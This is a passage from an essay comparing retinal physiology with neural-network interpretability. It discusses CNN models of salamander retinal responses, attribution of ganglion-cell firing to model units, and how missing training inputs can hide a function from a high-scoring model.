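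Part of this result follows from the networks' design. A convolutional network contains many copies of each unit, at different positions in the image. If a pattern repeats across the image, all the copies respond in much the same way, so they form a cluster whatever the filter detects. Most of the clusters in ResNet50 were groups of such copies. But the design doesn't guarantee that different filters will stay so far apart on the map, so that part is a real finding. It also doesn't seem to depend on the moving patterns. Dyballa, Hoseini and colleagues used ordinary photographs in a short abstract, *Deep artificial neural networks*, and reported similarly disconnected maps for AlexNet, VGG-16 and Inception-v3.

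The result supports the analogy less than the phrase "big retinas" suggests. The 2,000 units came from layers 23 to 40, so the study mainly shows that a classifier's middle and later layers are organised like a retina. If those layers are organised this way, the likeness isn't specific to early layers. The clusters also show that units come in distinct types, which makes it reasonable to sort them into families, but they don't show whether anyone understands what a family does.

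### Mistakes that don't depend on the tissue

The analogy is stronger when it concerns how people study the retina and neural networks. Physiologists went wrong partly because they summarised each cell by a single average filter, and researchers with complete access to a network can still make the same mistake.

In the classifiers built by Lindsey and colleagues, for example, retinas with a narrow output had similar centre-surround fields whatever the brain's depth, as long as the brain had at least one convolutional layer. Yet some of these retinas were considerably more linear than others. A researcher who looked only at the receptive fields would have concluded that they all did the same thing. To find the difference, the researchers had to compare a linear prediction with the units' responses to thousands of photographs.

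Labels can also mislead people in any system, as the name "triangle detector" does in InceptionV1. Once a neuron has a name, checking how later layers use it seems less necessary.

The third shared problem is a narrow choice of inputs. The best evidence about it comes from artificial networks trained to imitate a retina.

### Artificial networks that imitate a retina

Researchers at Stanford have built several such networks, including the one Carlsmith used to estimate the retina's computing power. In *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018) fitted an early version to 40 minutes of responses to white noise. It had two stages, each with filters followed by thresholds, and predicted spikes 53% better than linear-nonlinear models. Its internal units resembled bipolar cells.

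Two stages may not be enough to model the retina's response to natural scenes. In *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) trained networks of different depths to predict how ganglion cells in salamander retinas fired in response to photographs that jittered to imitate eye movements. Accuracy on new images rose up to three layers and then levelled off. The best networks came close to the limit set by the cells' own variability.

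These networks had about 150,000 parameters, compared with about 4,000 for the linear-nonlinear models. A network trained on 25 minutes of recordings beat a linear-nonlinear model trained on the full 60, even though one would expect the larger model to need more data. The networks also did better when the researchers trained them on white noise and tested them on natural scenes.

#### Units that match real cells

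In 2023, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a smaller network with eight types of unit in each of its first two layers. The third layer produced the ganglion cells' firing rates. They chose three layers because signals in the retina pass strong thresholds at three points: where bipolar cells release their signals, where amacrine cells release theirs, and where ganglion cells fire.

Researchers trained a neural network only on the output of retinal ganglion cells. They then showed it the same white noise they had used when recording 43 interneurons, and searched for the unit that best matched each interneuron. These matches were about as good as the best matches between two real interneurons. The network had therefore developed units that resemble real interneurons without being trained on recordings of them.

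The network's units match retinal cells, but they are connected differently. The researchers don't assume that each layer corresponds to one class of cell, and some amacrine cells matched units in the first layer. A unit in the network can excite some of its targets and inhibit others, which most retinal cells can't do. All signals in the network pass through the second layer, whereas bipolar cells in the retina also connect directly to ganglion cells. The network has 16 types of unit, far fewer than the 50 or more types of interneuron in a real retina, and the researchers expect that more realistic connections would require more types.

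#### What the training images left out

The researchers then ran a series of classic experiments on the network. It had been trained only on jittering photographs, with no moving objects or regular flashes, but its ganglion cells anticipated the position of a moving bar, fired together when the bar reversed, and responded to a missing flash. A version trained on white noise showed some of these effects more weakly and didn't respond to the missing flash.

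The network failed one test. It didn't distinguish an object moving against its background from movement of the whole image. The researchers suspected that the training images were the cause, because everything in them moved together. They trained new networks on the retina's responses to films of swimming fish, and these networks became sensitive to object motion.

This reproduces one of the physiologists' mistakes under controlled conditions. The first network was accurate on the kind of scene it was trained on and had the right general design for detecting object motion, but it lacked that function, and its high score did not reveal this. Someone who had studied it as a stand-in for the retina would have concluded that the salamander has no object-motion cells. The researchers noticed the missing function because Ölveczky, Baccus and Meister had found those cells in 2003.

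An early layer in a language model usually has no such list of known functions to check against. "@@" disrupts Haiku's line breaks, which is a small example of what ordinary prose can leave out.

### Taking the imitation apart

A network can predict the retina's responses well without explaining them. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review, notes that deep networks are currently the most successful models of retinal responses, but their flexibility makes them hard to interpret. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019), Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues asked whether such models just replace one complex system with another that nobody understands either. They tried to find out how a three-layer network of this kind produces four known retinal responses.

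Their method splits a ganglion cell's firing rate into contributions from the units in the first layer:

contribution of a unit = its activity × the average sensitivity of the firing rate to that unit

The average is over all strengths of the stimulus, from a blank screen up to the full stimulus. For example, a cell might fire at a rate of max(a + b − 3, 0), with a full stimulus that makes a = 4 and b = 2, so the rate is 3. If the stimulus fades in gradually, a + b reaches the threshold at half strength. Below that point, small changes in a or b don't affect the rate, and above it, they change the rate by the same amount. The average sensitivity is therefore 0.5, so a contributes 2 and b contributes 1, which add up to the full rate. Measuring the sensitivity only at a blank screen would give zero for both units and suggest that neither matters.

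The first layer had 8 types of unit at 36 by 36 positions, or 10,368 units. When the whole screen flashes, all units of one type have the same activity, so Tanaka and colleagues could add up the contributions within each type and compare eight totals. For a moving bar, they needed 288 totals. They then built a much smaller network from the few types that contributed most and checked whether it still produced the response.

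#### Three matches and a new hypothesis

In three of the four cases, the result agreed with an explanation that physiologists had already proposed. One of these cases is latency coding, in which a larger change in contrast makes ganglion cells respond sooner. In the reduced network, a fast OFF pathway excites the cell when the light dims, and a slower ON pathway then inhibits it. Stronger dimming increases the inhibition, which cuts off the later part of the response. Suppose the excitation is 2, 5, 6 and 4 at four successive moments, with hardly any inhibition, so the response peaks at the third moment. If the excitation doubles to 4, 10, 12 and 8 but inhibition removes 4 from the third value and 8 from the fourth, the peak moves to the second moment.

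The other two matches were for moving bars. Delayed inhibition cuts off the trailing edge of the activity when a bar moves steadily, and it sets the timing of the burst when a bar reverses.

The fourth case, the response to a missing flash, led to a new hypothesis. This response comes later when the flashes are further apart, and neither earlier model fully explains why. The oscillation model requires bipolar cells to adjust to the rhythm of the flashes, and recordings suggest that they don't. The model that combines ON and OFF signals correctly predicts the shift in the start of the burst but not the shift in its peak.

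In the network, Tanaka and colleagues found three important pathways, one OFF and two ON. The OFF pathway mostly produces the small responses to the regular flashes. One ON pathway adds up several recent flashes, so it contributes strongly only when the flashes are rapid, and it acts early. The other responds only to the last flash and acts late. With rapid flashes, both ON pathways contribute and the burst peaks early, while with slower flashes the late pathway dominates.

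#### A test with an answer key

Researchers who explain part of a language model can usually check their explanation only against the model itself. The retina provides an independent check, because physiologists had worked out some of its mechanisms with electrodes and drugs before anyone built these networks. If the method had identified the wrong units, or if the network had learned to imitate the retina through unrelated mechanisms, the extracted mechanisms probably wouldn't have matched. So the three matches are evidence for the method and for the network as a model of the retina.

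However, the accepted explanations of how the retina works can be too simple, and the 2019 analysis of latency coding agreed with one that was. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed latency coding again in 2023, they found that excitation and inhibition within the OFF pathway also produce the effect, as they do within the ON pathway. They then re-examined the old drug experiments and saw that the OFF pathway still responds sooner to stronger stimuli when the ON pathway is blocked.

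The new hypothesis has changed too. The 2023 analysis also found three important types of unit for the missing flash, but two were OFF and only one was ON. Both versions can reproduce the timing of the burst, so recordings from real bipolar cells are needed to show which, if either, the retina uses.

Success here also doesn't show that the approach would work on deeper networks. The network had only three layers, and the analysis went straight from the output to the first one, treating everything in between as an average sensitivity. That loses little with only one layer in between, but in a model with dozens of layers, the intermediate steps are much of what needs explaining. Tanaka and colleagues hoped others would apply their method repeatedly to deeper models of the cortex, but left this to future work.

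The retina researchers also had decades of physiology to guide their choice of what to explain. Each of the four responses had a clear definition and a simple stimulus, and the uniform flashes and bars let them reduce thousands of units to a handful of numbers. A researcher studying layer 48 of GPT-3 would first have to discover which computations are there, and a typical paragraph of text has no symmetry that would shrink the problem in the same way.
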